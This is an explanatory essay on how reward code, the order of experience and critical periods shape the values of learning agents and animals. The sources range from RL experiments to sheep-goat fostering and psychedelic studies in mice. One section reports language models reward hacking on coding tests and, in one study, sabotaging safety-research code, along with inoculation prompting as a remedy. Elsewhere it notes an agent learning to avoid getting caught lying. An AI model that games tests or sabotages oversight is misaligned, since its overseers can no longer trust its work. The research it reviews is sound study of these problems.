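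The difficulty is greater for social feelings. Marblestone imagined how ashamed he would feel if Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly on the podcast. No gene encodes LeCun, podcasts or theories, yet the thought still triggers an innate reaction.

The argument depends on how unpredictable the cortex is. The reader who raised edge detection also pointed out that sensory areas contain orderly maps, which look much the same in species that separated tens of millions of years ago. Genes could use something that always forms in the same place. This might help with edges and perhaps faces, but not with a concept like a podcast, which did not exist when the genes evolved.

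### A reward function with learned parts

Byrnes proposes that genes build a crude detector and a learned predictor extends it. In his spider example from *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), the superior colliculus reacts to something that skitters, and the brainstem makes the person jittery. The detector will also react to some harmless spiders and miss a dangerous one that keeps still.

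Meanwhile, a small group of neurons, probably in the striatum or amygdala, learns to predict this reaction from activity in the cortex. A moment later, the reaction either happens or doesn't, and any error in the prediction adjusts the predictor. Since the predictor receives learned concepts as input, it can come to respond to the word "spider". Its output can also trigger the reaction, so a person gets nervous on hearing that there is a spider behind them.

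A toy version in Python might look like this:

```
jittery = skittering_seen or spider_predictor(thoughts) > 0.5
if jittery:
    reward = reward - 1
```

Suppose the predictor adds up a weight for each thought the person is having, and all the weights start at 0. The correct answer is 1 if the person sees something skitter and 0 if they look around and see nothing. After each event, the weight of every active thought changes by half the error.

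| Event | Prediction beforehand | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "basement" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spider in the basement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An empty basement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Another spider in the basement | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The thought of a spider now gives a prediction of 0.625. This is above the threshold, so a conversation about spiders lowers the person's reward by 1 even if there are none in the room. The thought of the basement gives only 0.375, so it doesn't lower the reward. The three lines of code contain the threshold and the size of the penalty, but a reader would also need the weights to tell whether the word "spider" lowers this person's reward.

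A critic told Byrnes that fear should spread to everything the person had in mind when the spider appeared, including the basement, a companion and the fabric of their clothes. Byrnes replied in a comment on the same post that the spider grabs the person's attention, which can shift about ten times a second, so they are mostly thinking about the spider when the predictor learns. In the toy example, visiting the empty basement also helps by lowering the basement's weight, though some real predictors may stop being corrected at all.

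Byrnes thinks a similar predictor detects people. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and human touch. A learned predictor then comes to recognise the thought of a person, including someone who isn't there. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), this predictor learns only while the senses confirm that a person is present, but the brain still uses its output at other times.

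Without the pause in learning, every thought of an absent friend would count as a false alarm. Under the learning rule from the spider example, the weight for that friend would halve each time, leaving only 3 per cent after five thoughts. The pause could explain why people continue to care about friends they can't see. Byrnes extends this to aliens he could never meet, who might have no faces and speak by gurgling. He would refuse to vaporise a planet of them in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever find out. An AI whose reward function depended only on what others could observe would get no penalty for accepting.

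Songbirds provide some evidence that a reward can depend on something learned. Marblestone writes in the magazine Asterisk that a young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely its own notes match. The signal is weaker when the bird sings to a mate, which fits the idea that it is no longer practising. If Marblestone is right, the genes supply an instruction to match the older bird's song, which the young bird learns from experience. In a footnote to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes accepts that some dopamine neurons signal how good the song is, but he isn't sure whether the bird compares it with a memory, an innate template or something else.

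If the brain's reward function works this way, reading it would be like reading a program that calls a trained network. The fixed part would show which crude cues train each predictor, when the predictor learns and how its output affects the reward, but not which thoughts activate the predictor. Knowing what a predictor was trained to predict would help researchers guess what it had learned. They could also test it, but they would be as uncertain about unfamiliar cases as they are with a reward model. They would also have to repeat the tests, because the predictor keeps changing as the person learns.

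### What is known about social drives

Byrnes wants to write the human social drives as readable pseudocode. He proposes one circuit that would account for several of them. When a person notices someone else, their attention briefly moves away from their own bodily sensations. The brainstem can then treat any feeling the cortex produces at that moment as a guess about what the other person feels. A guess of pleasure is rewarding if the other person is a friend, and a guess of pain is rewarding if they are an enemy.

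Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with them, and that person is often thinking about them at the time. So one fairly short rule might produce compassion, spite and a desire for approval. But a reader could not tell from the rule whom a given person will be kind to, because who counts as a friend depends largely on experience.

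Laboratory experiments have studied simpler drives than these. Marblestone cites a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that control the need for company. One group is active while a mouse is isolated, and another when it rejoins other mice. Satisfying the need required touch. A programmer could write this as a short rule in which the need grows during isolation and falls with contact. Marblestone also mentions work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on different hypothalamic neurons, which combine a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. These experiments support the idea that the hypothalamus contains specific social drives, but they don't test whether a learned predictor lets a person feel for someone who is absent.

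Byrnes considers the innate detectors and learned predictors "rock-solid", but describes his circuits for particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". His May 2026 revision of the paper still has the word "sketch" in its title. In the summary of an earlier talk, he predicted that the true account of drives such as revenge and fairness would be "far more convoluted" than anything he had seen in the literature.

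Innate drives may also explain less of human morality than he hopes. One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that for most of history people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer and felt little compassion. The reader concluded that people learn much of their morality from culture and argument. If so, programmers who copied the social drives perfectly would still have to give the AI the right upbringing.

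A brain-like AGI would not need every drive that people have. *Two subsystems* suggests that it could do without hunger or a fear of spiders, and might need curiosity only early in training. Byrnes thinks it could also be highly intelligent without the social drives. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Developers could therefore write a much shorter reward function than the brain's and still get a capable machine, even if they left out the social drives he most wants them to copy.

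## Why the order of experience changes what an agent values

A programmer who knows the reward function still has to allow for the agent's history. Under strict conditions, agents with the same reward code and environment eventually reach the same values whatever their histories, but real agents break those conditions in several ways.

### When the history washes out

Q-learning is a close relative of the TD learning in the corridor example. The agent keeps a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. When it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, it updates that entry:

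Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here "max" means the highest value in the table for any action b in the new situation. The learning rate α and the discount factor γ work as before.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry in the table converges to its correct value with probability 1, whatever numbers the table started with. The correct values are unique, even if several policies tie for best. This holds if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, the rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the successive learning rates for each entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The infinite sum lets the agent recover from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random fluctuations die away.

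Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each experience goes on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting values at the bottom. To take an action, a player searches down from the top for a card with the same situation and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the learning rate for that experience. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next situation written there and continues with only the older cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. The agent's table always holds exactly the right values for this game. As the stack grows, a player who starts at the top becomes less likely to reach the early cards before discounting makes further rewards negligible, so the first experiences lose their influence.

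The theorem also applies when someone edits the reward code halfway through training. The old values become the new starting point, and the table converges to the correct values for the new code as long as the conditions still hold.

Q-learning can learn about the best action while the agent is trying out others. The TD rule from the corridor instead learns how good a situation is given what the agent actually does there, so the values it learns depend on how the agent explores. Singh et al. point out that a convergence proof for such "on-policy" methods has to specify the exploration in more detail than one for Q-learning.

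### When the agent stops exploring

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 1. Option B alternates between rewards of +10 and −6, which average 2, so B is better in the long run. The agent tries B once and A once, in that order, then always picks the option with the higher average reward so far.

If B's first reward is −6, the agent values B at −6 and A at 1. It then picks A every time, so it never gets another reward from B and keeps valuing B at −6. If B's first reward is +10, the agent's average for B starts at 10 and settles towards 2 without ever falling below it, so the agent always picks B.

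Now the programmer edits the code so that every payment from B is 10 higher. The second agent's estimate of B rises towards 12. The first agent doesn't change, because it never picks B and so never receives the new payment. An edit to A would affect the first agent, but slowly. If it has already picked A 100 times and the programmer cuts A's payment from 1 to −10, it must pick A another 176 times before its average for A drops below −6 and it goes back to B.

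Making the first agent try B once more would not be enough to correct it.

| Number of times the agent has tried B | Average if −6 came first | Average if +10 came first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 4.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 3.14 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 2.89 |

After the second try, the unlucky agent's average is 2, so it chooses B again, gets −6 and gives up on B again. The same thing happens after the fourth and sixth tries. Its average for B stays above 1 only from the eighth try onwards. If the agent picked B at random about once in every 100 choices, it would make the four random picks it needs in about 400 choices. A small, constant amount of exploration can therefore do what the edit could not. But programmers often reduce exploration as training goes on, since random actions reduce the agent's reward.

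An agent that overrates an option will choose it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates an option will avoid it and keep the mistaken belief. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They show that, as a result, even learners with no dislike of risk avoid risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with bad options. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners that choose a disliked option less often without giving it up.

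People seem to do something similar. Denrell's research page, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites a study which found that executives took on less debt and invested less if they had earlier worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. This is only a correlation, and such executives may differ from others in other ways. Other research found that people underestimate how trustworthy others are, perhaps because someone who distrusts strangers rarely gives them a chance to prove him wrong. Friends and bosses can break the cycle by pushing people to do things they would have avoided. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) argues that feedback from early experience can compound small differences between individual animals.

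In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), agents played the six segments of the first level in reverse order, which put some of the hardest obstacles first. They won 48.5 per cent of games on average, 46 percentage points less than with the usual order. While random exploration was decreasing, the agents learned mostly from games that ended in an early death, so they undervalued later parts of the level.

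Reversing the segments may make the level harder, so the gap between the two orders is weak evidence of path dependence. The differences among the ten reversed runs are stronger evidence. Four agents ended up winning less than a tenth of their games, while four others recovered from the bad start. The agents trained on the same level with the same method and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

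### When the learner is a network

Watkins and Dayan's theorem also assumes that the agent stores its value estimates in a table, where changing one entry doesn't change the others. Modern agents use neural networks, where an update for one situation changes weights that the network uses for every situation. Those weights also affect what the agent does next, and therefore what experience it learns from.

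*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how the order of experience can trap an agent. The task had four stages, and at each one the agent could try to leave with an immediate reward or advance towards a final one. A failed attempt used up some of its limited time. Agents with a very narrow internal representation learned to value leaving above advancing in all 60 runs. Agents with a wide one learned the opposite in all 60 of their runs and earned nearly three times as much reward. The narrow agents had trouble keeping the skills for the two actions separate, and their mistakes stopped them from reaching the later stages, where they could have practised.

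The researchers then compared pairs of narrow agents with the same training budget. In each pair, one agent temporarily started its episodes at any of the four stages, then returned to ordinary training. That agent finished with a higher return in all 20 pairs. The temporary change in experience had a lasting effect, although the researchers had not changed the reward function or enlarged the network.

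Early experience can also damage a network's ability to learn from later experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, they let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

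No practical training schedule is that extreme, but many agents have a milder form of the same problem. They store experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it, so older experiences have more chances to be sampled. If an agent collects a million experiences and replays one at random after each, it will replay the 100th about nine times on average and the 500,000th less than once.

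In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was learning badly because it made nine updates per step. They gave its stored experiences to a fresh copy with random weights, which quickly learned to run almost as well as possible. The first agent's experiences contained what it needed, but its network could no longer learn from them. The researchers then periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experiences. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656. Resetting worked even when the new weights came from the same random seed as the original ones, so unlucky starting weights probably didn't cause the poor learning.

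Later research changed the explanation more than the finding. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, traced much of the damage to value estimates that grow out of control early in training. Adding a simple normalisation step to prevent this let agents learn from many updates per step without resets. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have moved from blaming early overfitting to identifying measurable causes, such as neurons that stop responding. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) finds that resets alone are not enough, because the replay buffer is still weighted towards old experiences.

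All of this research measures how well agents perform, and a robot that has never learned to run has not acquired a competing goal. Still, a bad value function contributed to the failure, and reading the reward code would not have revealed it.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent runs through a level, dodges enemies and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

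The reward code was correct, but in training, a rule that gave a reward of 10 for reaching the end would have produced the same rewards as one that gave 10 for the coin, so the programmer could have swapped them without changing what the agent learned. Changing the levels worked much better. When coins were placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents were far more likely to go for the coin.

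The actor and the critic had also learned different things. When shown 950 images from the game, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. Someone inspecting the critic might have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the actor had learned to keep moving right.

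Two other experiments in the same paper had similar results. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and picked the gem 89 per cent of the time. During training, other agents got a reward for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were later plentiful, they went out of their way to collect far more than they could use.

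*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result. It also found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin influenced the standard agent's behaviour. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. An agent trained with a different method, ACE, went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

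Unlike the agents in the Mario runs, these agents learned the same wrong goal across random seeds. The result depended on which levels they had seen, with no sign that the order mattered. A programmer who knew the levels and the learning algorithm well might have predicted it, but not from the reward code alone.

Other results vary widely with the random seed. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on the same task, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms.

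### When a prediction confirms itself

More experience would have helped the agent that gave up on option B, but it does not always help, because some learners generate the evidence for their own predictions.

In the toy spider detector, a person becomes jittery if something skitters or if the learned predictor's score is above 0.5. Suppose this time the predictor learns from whether the person became jittery, whatever the cause. After each encounter, its score for spiders moves 30 per cent of the way towards 1 if the person became jittery, or towards 0 if not.

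Two people each meet four spiders, two that skitter and two that keep still. One meets both skittering spiders first, and the other alternates between the two kinds.

| Order of spiders | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skittering, skittering, still, still | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Skittering, still, skittering, still | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

After two frights, the first person's score is just above the threshold. The third spider does nothing, but the predictor makes the person jittery anyway and then counts the jitters as a correct prediction. From then on, every harmless spider strengthens the fear. The second person's score never passes the threshold, so harmless spiders keep lowering the score.

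The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls beliefs that resist evidence in this way "trapped priors". *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* uses the idea to explain phobias. If the thought of a spider causes a strong reaction, the brain doesn't register that the garden spider was harmless. The fear may survive thousands of encounters and fade only with carefully designed exposure therapy. In the toy example, a therapist could start with a weak trigger, such as a small drawing, that keeps the score below 0.5. The person stays calm, and the predictor gets some evidence against the fear.

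The trap in the toy example is harder to escape than most real ones, since many people get over a fear of spiders. Unlike in the earlier examples, editing the code would work immediately. If the predictor could no longer trigger the reaction, the first person would escape the trap, but they would also stop reacting to warnings about spiders they can't see.

### The same rewards in language models

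In language models, the same rewards can have different effects depending on what the model was doing or thinking when it earned them.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Alex Turner and colleagues asked a model to solve coding problems, with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They discarded every answer that cheated, then trained the model on the honest ones with the instruction removed. The model cheated more afterwards. They argued that the reasoning in the honest answers still dwelt on cheating, and that training had reinforced this reasoning too.

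*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and also began to behave badly elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research. The researchers then tried inoculation prompting, which meant adding a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The reward function still rewarded cheating and the model still cheated on almost every task, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

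These models had already learned from human text, in which people who cheat often do other bad things too. The extra line may have worked by breaking that association, which an agent that had never read human text might not have.

What a model learns before reinforcement learning can also persist through it. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gave several language-model agents identical reinforcement learning on three benchmarks. Agents that had previously learned from both expert demonstrations and the results of their own actions finished with higher scores than agents that had only imitated experts. The gap sometimes narrowed during reinforcement learning but never reversed. These scores measure ability, and the agents' values may have differed less.

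### Keep updating the values, or stop?

Byrnes says programmers face a trade-off between over-sculpting and under-sculpting an AGI's desires. He distinguishes learning that only updates a person's picture of the world, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that gives them a new desire, such as trying a new hobby and enjoying it. An AGI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but programmers could slow down or stop the updates to its desires.

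If the updates continue, the agent's values match the reward function more and more closely. People can then read the code to predict which strategies it would rate highly, but they may miss the best ones, just as a chess player can't predict the next move of a much stronger program. The danger is specification gaming, because the values also come to fit any mistakes in the code. Byrnes compares this pressure to a river that "wants to flow into the sea".

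Stopping the updates relieves the pressure but leaves the agent with whatever values it has at the time. Those values may depend on quirks of the learning algorithm and training environment, and perhaps even on the random seed. An agent may also prevent some updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change it. In animals, some kinds of learning slow with age.

Stopping an agent's learning in time would work only if the agent learned the intended value before it learned to exploit mistakes in the code, and Byrnes doubts that it would. For example, he expects the agent to learn first to avoid getting caught lying, because people's annoyance is so easy to observe. He thinks blocking only certain updates is more promising, and that the brain does this with its detector of people.

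He calls path dependence the "minor" peril of stopping because people can still make some guesses about the result. The experiments give this claim mixed support. The CoinRun agents all learned the same wrong goal, and that kind of regularity makes guessing possible. The Mario agents differed widely after the same training, and nobody could have predicted from the code which of them would fail.

The "major" peril, in his view, is that the agent may extend its concepts badly to new situations. Suppose an AGI values "human flourishing" and its desires then stop changing. It later considers an action that fits some of the concept's associations but not others, such as talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would imagine the case from several angles and see how they felt about it, but an AGI without human social drives would lack those reactions. It might settle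 on a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it does not care about.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether they approve of it, so the concept seems to extend perfectly to that future.

One reader of *Perils* objected that Anthropic's Claude models already reason sensibly about unusual moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by saying that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so even bizarre scenarios may be familiar to a language model. He thinks a powerful AGI would create situations as new to it as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian. Researchers also disagree about how bad the errors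 would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting extinction, but admits this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument".

### Shards and culture

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, treats path dependence as central to how values form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. If a toddler grabs some juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the juice. The toddler comes to want juice when it is nearby, even without a concept of reward. Early shards then affect later experience. For example, a child who already likes dogs will spend more time with them and form more values around them.

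Under shard theory, a rough reward function might be enough, even if it would be unsafe to maximise, as long as it rewarded the right behaviour early on. The agent would then care about what it had learned to pursue and might protect those values as it grew more capable. The two-option agent shows that an early preference can last, even if it is the wrong one. Shard theorists would still have to know which experiences produce which shards, and the language-model results suggest that even the wording of a prompt matters.

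Byrnes agrees that early values can last if something blocks further updates, but otherwise he expects continued learning to pull them towards the reward function. The two views therefore lead to different predictions about a capable agent with good early values, an imperfect reward function and many more years of learning.

Culture complicates both accounts. The reader who thinks people learn much of their morality from culture gave the example of impartial concern for all suffering. Hardly anyone believed in it before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel it deeply. The reader suggested that these people met the idea often enough for it to become one of their values, rather than just part of their picture of the world. Cooperation can also spread because it benefits selfish people. If culture shapes values in these ways, two people with the same innate drives could have very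 different values because they were born in different centuries.

Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, especially from those they look up to. Successful movements also appeal to feelings people already have, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice. He pointed out that nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. He accepts that innate drives push people in many directions at once and may not determine the values a person ends up with.

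## Critical periods and imprinting

The agent that gave up on option B could have made that mistake at any age, but in animals, age often matters too. An experience during a critical period has lasting effects that it would not have later. If critical periods fix what an animal wants while its innate drives stay the same, a brain-like AGI might also keep early values that a later edit to its reward code couldn't change.

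### How a critical period ends

The best-understood critical period concerns vision. In 1970, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that sewing one of a kitten's eyes shut for a few days in the fourth or fifth week of life was enough to make many neurons in the visual cortex respond mainly to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect. Eye closure changed what the kittens could see, not what they wanted, so these results are only indirect evidence about values.

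Studies of the visual cortex have, however, taught researchers a lot about how such periods start and stop. A period can begin only once certain inhibitory neurons have matured. These neurons quiet their neighbours with a chemical messenger called GABA. In 1998, Takao Hensch and colleagues found that mice with too little GABA never entered the critical period unless they received diazepam (Valium), which strengthens GABA's effect. Later, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around many of these neurons and helps to stabilise their connections. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues found that these nets restrain change in the adult cortex. After they dissolved the nets in adult rats with an enzyme, closing one eye changed the cortex again.

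The same kind of net seems to protect some learned fears. If a very young rodent learns that a sound predicts a shock, and then hears the sound many times without one, the fear can disappear for good. In an adult, it tends to come back. In 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues showed that after dissolving the nets in an adult mouse's amygdala, they could permanently erase fears, but only ones the mouse learned after the treatment. *Critical Period Plasticity as a Framework for Psychedelic-Assisted Psychotherapy* also compares this age limit with the one for vision. A fear is a learned value, and the innate dislike of pain stays the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that biology can make values harder to undo after a certain age.

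### Lambs raised by goats

Keith Kendrick, a neuroscientist then at the Babraham Institute in Cambridge, tested whether a mother's species determines which mates her young later prefer. For *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (1998), Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep (21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*).

The foster families lived in mixed groups, so the young animals could meet their own species from the start. Some had a sibling of their own species and others had one of their foster mother's species. For comparison, other lambs and kids grew up in the same groups with mothers of their own species.

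*Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* (Kendrick, 2002) describes the daily tests at sexual maturity, in which each animal could choose between tethered males and females of both species. Fostered males almost always chose to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species. Fostered females ended up choosing the two species about equally. Animals with mothers of their own species chose only that species, so growing up among both species did not by itself cause the change. The sibling's species made no difference. The fostered animals also preferred photographs of faces from their foster mother's species.

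Kendrick found no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently. The researchers also castrated some males within two days of birth. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that this slightly weakened the males' social preference for the foster species, but after a short course of testosterone, their mating preference matched that of other males. Kendrick suspects that testosterone before birth makes the male brain more open to the mother's influence.

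The researchers then kept the fostered animals in flocks of their own species for three years (four, according to Kendrick's lecture) and retested them every year. The males' preferences hardly changed. Within one or two years, the females were mating only with their own species, although they kept some social interest in females of the foster species.

Upbringing affected some behaviours much more than others. Goats usually play and groom themselves more than sheep do, and fostered animals of both species became more like their foster species in how much they played and groomed. But they still climbed, called, browsed and fought like their own species.

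The males' lasting preference could mean that their values had stopped updating, or that early experience had changed their reward function. If a ram raised by a goat found goats more rewarding for the rest of his life, his values would match his rewards. A simpler possibility is that the rams had few experiences that could lower their value for goats, since the flocks contained no animals of the foster species. Kendrick notes that the males still found their own species attractive and sometimes mated with it, especially if they had no other choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show when the period ends, because all the fostering began at birth.

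An earlier experiment found much more flexibility. Price and Tomlinson (1979), in *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth and bottle-fed them. Fifteen of the lambs each lived with a kid, and the other animals lived in pairs of their own species. At about eight months, the researchers put each animal in a field with a pen of rams and a pen of male goats, and measured how long it stayed within a metre of each pen. Animals raised with the other species spent more time near that species than animals raised with their own kind did.

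After another 34 to 90 days with only their own species, this difference disappeared. The reversal was more complete in goats that had spent at least 57 days with other goats. The test was imperfect because the penned goats were livelier than the sheep and attracted even some sheep that had never met a goat.

Price and Tomlinson measured whose company the animals sought, not whom they mated with. That can't fully explain why their results differ from Kendrick's, because Kendrick's males kept their social preferences too. But Kendrick's animals had bonded with a mother, while Price and Tomlinson's had bonded with a companion of their own age, and a bond with a mother may last longer.

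### Imprinting in birds

Some birds form their first attachment within hours of hatching, a process called filial imprinting. If a gosling has no mother nearby about 24 hours after hatching, it will bond even with a lifeless object, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychedelic Drug MDMA May Reawaken ‘Critical Period’ in Brain* (2019). By 48 hours, it can no longer form this bond.

Early attachments can also affect a bird's choice of mate. Scientific American's *Newborns Can Bond to a "Mother" from a Different Species* describes Tex, a whooping crane that zookeepers raised by hand. She ignored a male crane and danced only for people. She laid her first egg at age ten, after the crane expert George Archibald had lived with her for several months and joined in her courtship dances.

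In experiments from the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that chicks with almost no visual experience came to prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object such as a red box. The hen's head and neck mattered most. Damage to one part of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to prefer a particular object but left the innate preference for the hen intact. So chicks seem to have a crude innate detector that guides a separate learning system, much as in Byrnes's spider example.

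Imprinting is also less permanent than early researchers believed. A chick that has imprinted on one object can come to prefer another after enough time with it. But in 1981, Jeremy Cherfas and A. Scott found that some of these chicks returned to the first object after a period alone, so the new preference had not erased the old one.

Thyroid hormone controls when the critical period starts. In 2012, Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training a chick to imprint causes the active form of the hormone to flow into its brain, which opens the period and extends it to more than a week. Chicks that had missed the period could still imprint if the researchers injected the hormone. These chicks had no earlier attachment, so the injection let them form a first value rather than replace an existing one.

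### People who grow up together

In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood rarely become sexually interested in each other. Israeli kibbutzim provided a test because unrelated children there used to grow up together in small groups. In 1971, Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages between people from kibbutzim and found none between two people who had spent all of their first six years in the same group.

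Arthur Wolf studied a different custom in Taiwan, where some families adopted a young girl to raise as their son's future wife. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who first met as adults. The effect was strongest when the girl arrived before about age three.

Critics offer other explanations for both findings. Each kibbutz group was small, and people may have married outsiders for many reasons. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 people who grew up on kibbutzim, many of whom remembered being attracted to others in their group. In Taiwan, families often treated adopted girls badly, and the marriages had low status. This could explain unhappy marriages in general, but it explains less clearly why a girl's age at adoption would matter so much.

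Evolution may have specified a general rule for avoiding incest, with experience determining whom it applies to. In 2007, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found that people who had lived with a sibling for longer felt more disgust at the thought of sex with that sibling. The length of time mattered much less for older siblings, who had usually seen their mother caring for the younger one as a baby. The researchers proposed that the brain uses both cues to estimate who is a relative. If they are right, people's lack of sexual interest in childhood companions follows from their innate reward function, even when the companion is unrelated. This evidence is all correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign children to families.

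### Reopening a critical period in mice

Mice seem to have a critical period for learning from the company of other mice. In *Oxytocin-dependent reopening of a social reward learning critical period with MDMA*, Nardou, Lewis and colleagues (2019) put mice with their cage mates for 24 hours on one kind of bedding, then alone for 24 hours on another. Each mouse could then choose between the two. A mouse that had learned to associate the first bedding with company would spend more time on it.

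The researchers tested males at 14 ages. The preference peaked at 42 days and was no longer detectable at 98 days. Females followed largely the same pattern. In a similar test with cocaine, mice of both ages learned equally well, so the adults could still connect a bedding with a reward.

A single dose of MDMA (ecstasy) restored social learning in adult mice. The effect began within six hours, lasted at least two weeks and was gone by four weeks. Mice that were alone when they received the drug showed no effect. Nardou and colleagues traced the effect to oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds. Oxytocin weakens certain connections in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, and this response was smaller in older mice. Blocking oxytocin's receptors there stopped MDMA from working. Using light to activate the nerve endings that release oxytocin restored social learning without the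 drug.

The same laboratory later extended the result to other drugs. Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, gave adult male mice single doses and tested different groups at different times.

| Drug | Latest test with social learning | First test without it | Length of effects in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketamine | 2 days | 1 week | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
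| Psilocybin | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 3 to 6 hours |
| MDMA | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 to 6 hours |
| LSD | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 to 10 hours |
| Ibogaine | 4 weeks | None found | 36 to 72 hours |

The drugs act on different receptors, so the researchers looked for a shared effect. They measured gene activity after giving three of them, ketamine, LSD and MDMA. While the critical period was open, activity differed in several genes that affect the material around cells, which includes perineuronal nets. Nardou and colleagues speculate that psychedelics might reopen many critical periods. They cite evidence that repeated doses of ketamine reopen one in vision.

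Lu, White and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin's effects on mouse behavior*, ran the same experiments in five laboratories, with about 200 mice per experiment, and detected no effect of psilocybin on social reward learning. They used 2 milligrams per kilogram, nearly seven times the dose in the 2023 study, where the effects depended on dose. The lower dose may therefore still work. But the 2023 psilocybin results came from one laboratory, with about 15 to 22 mice in each psilocybin group, so the failure of a much larger study to find an effect is a serious reason to doubt them. It does not directly affect the MDMA results.

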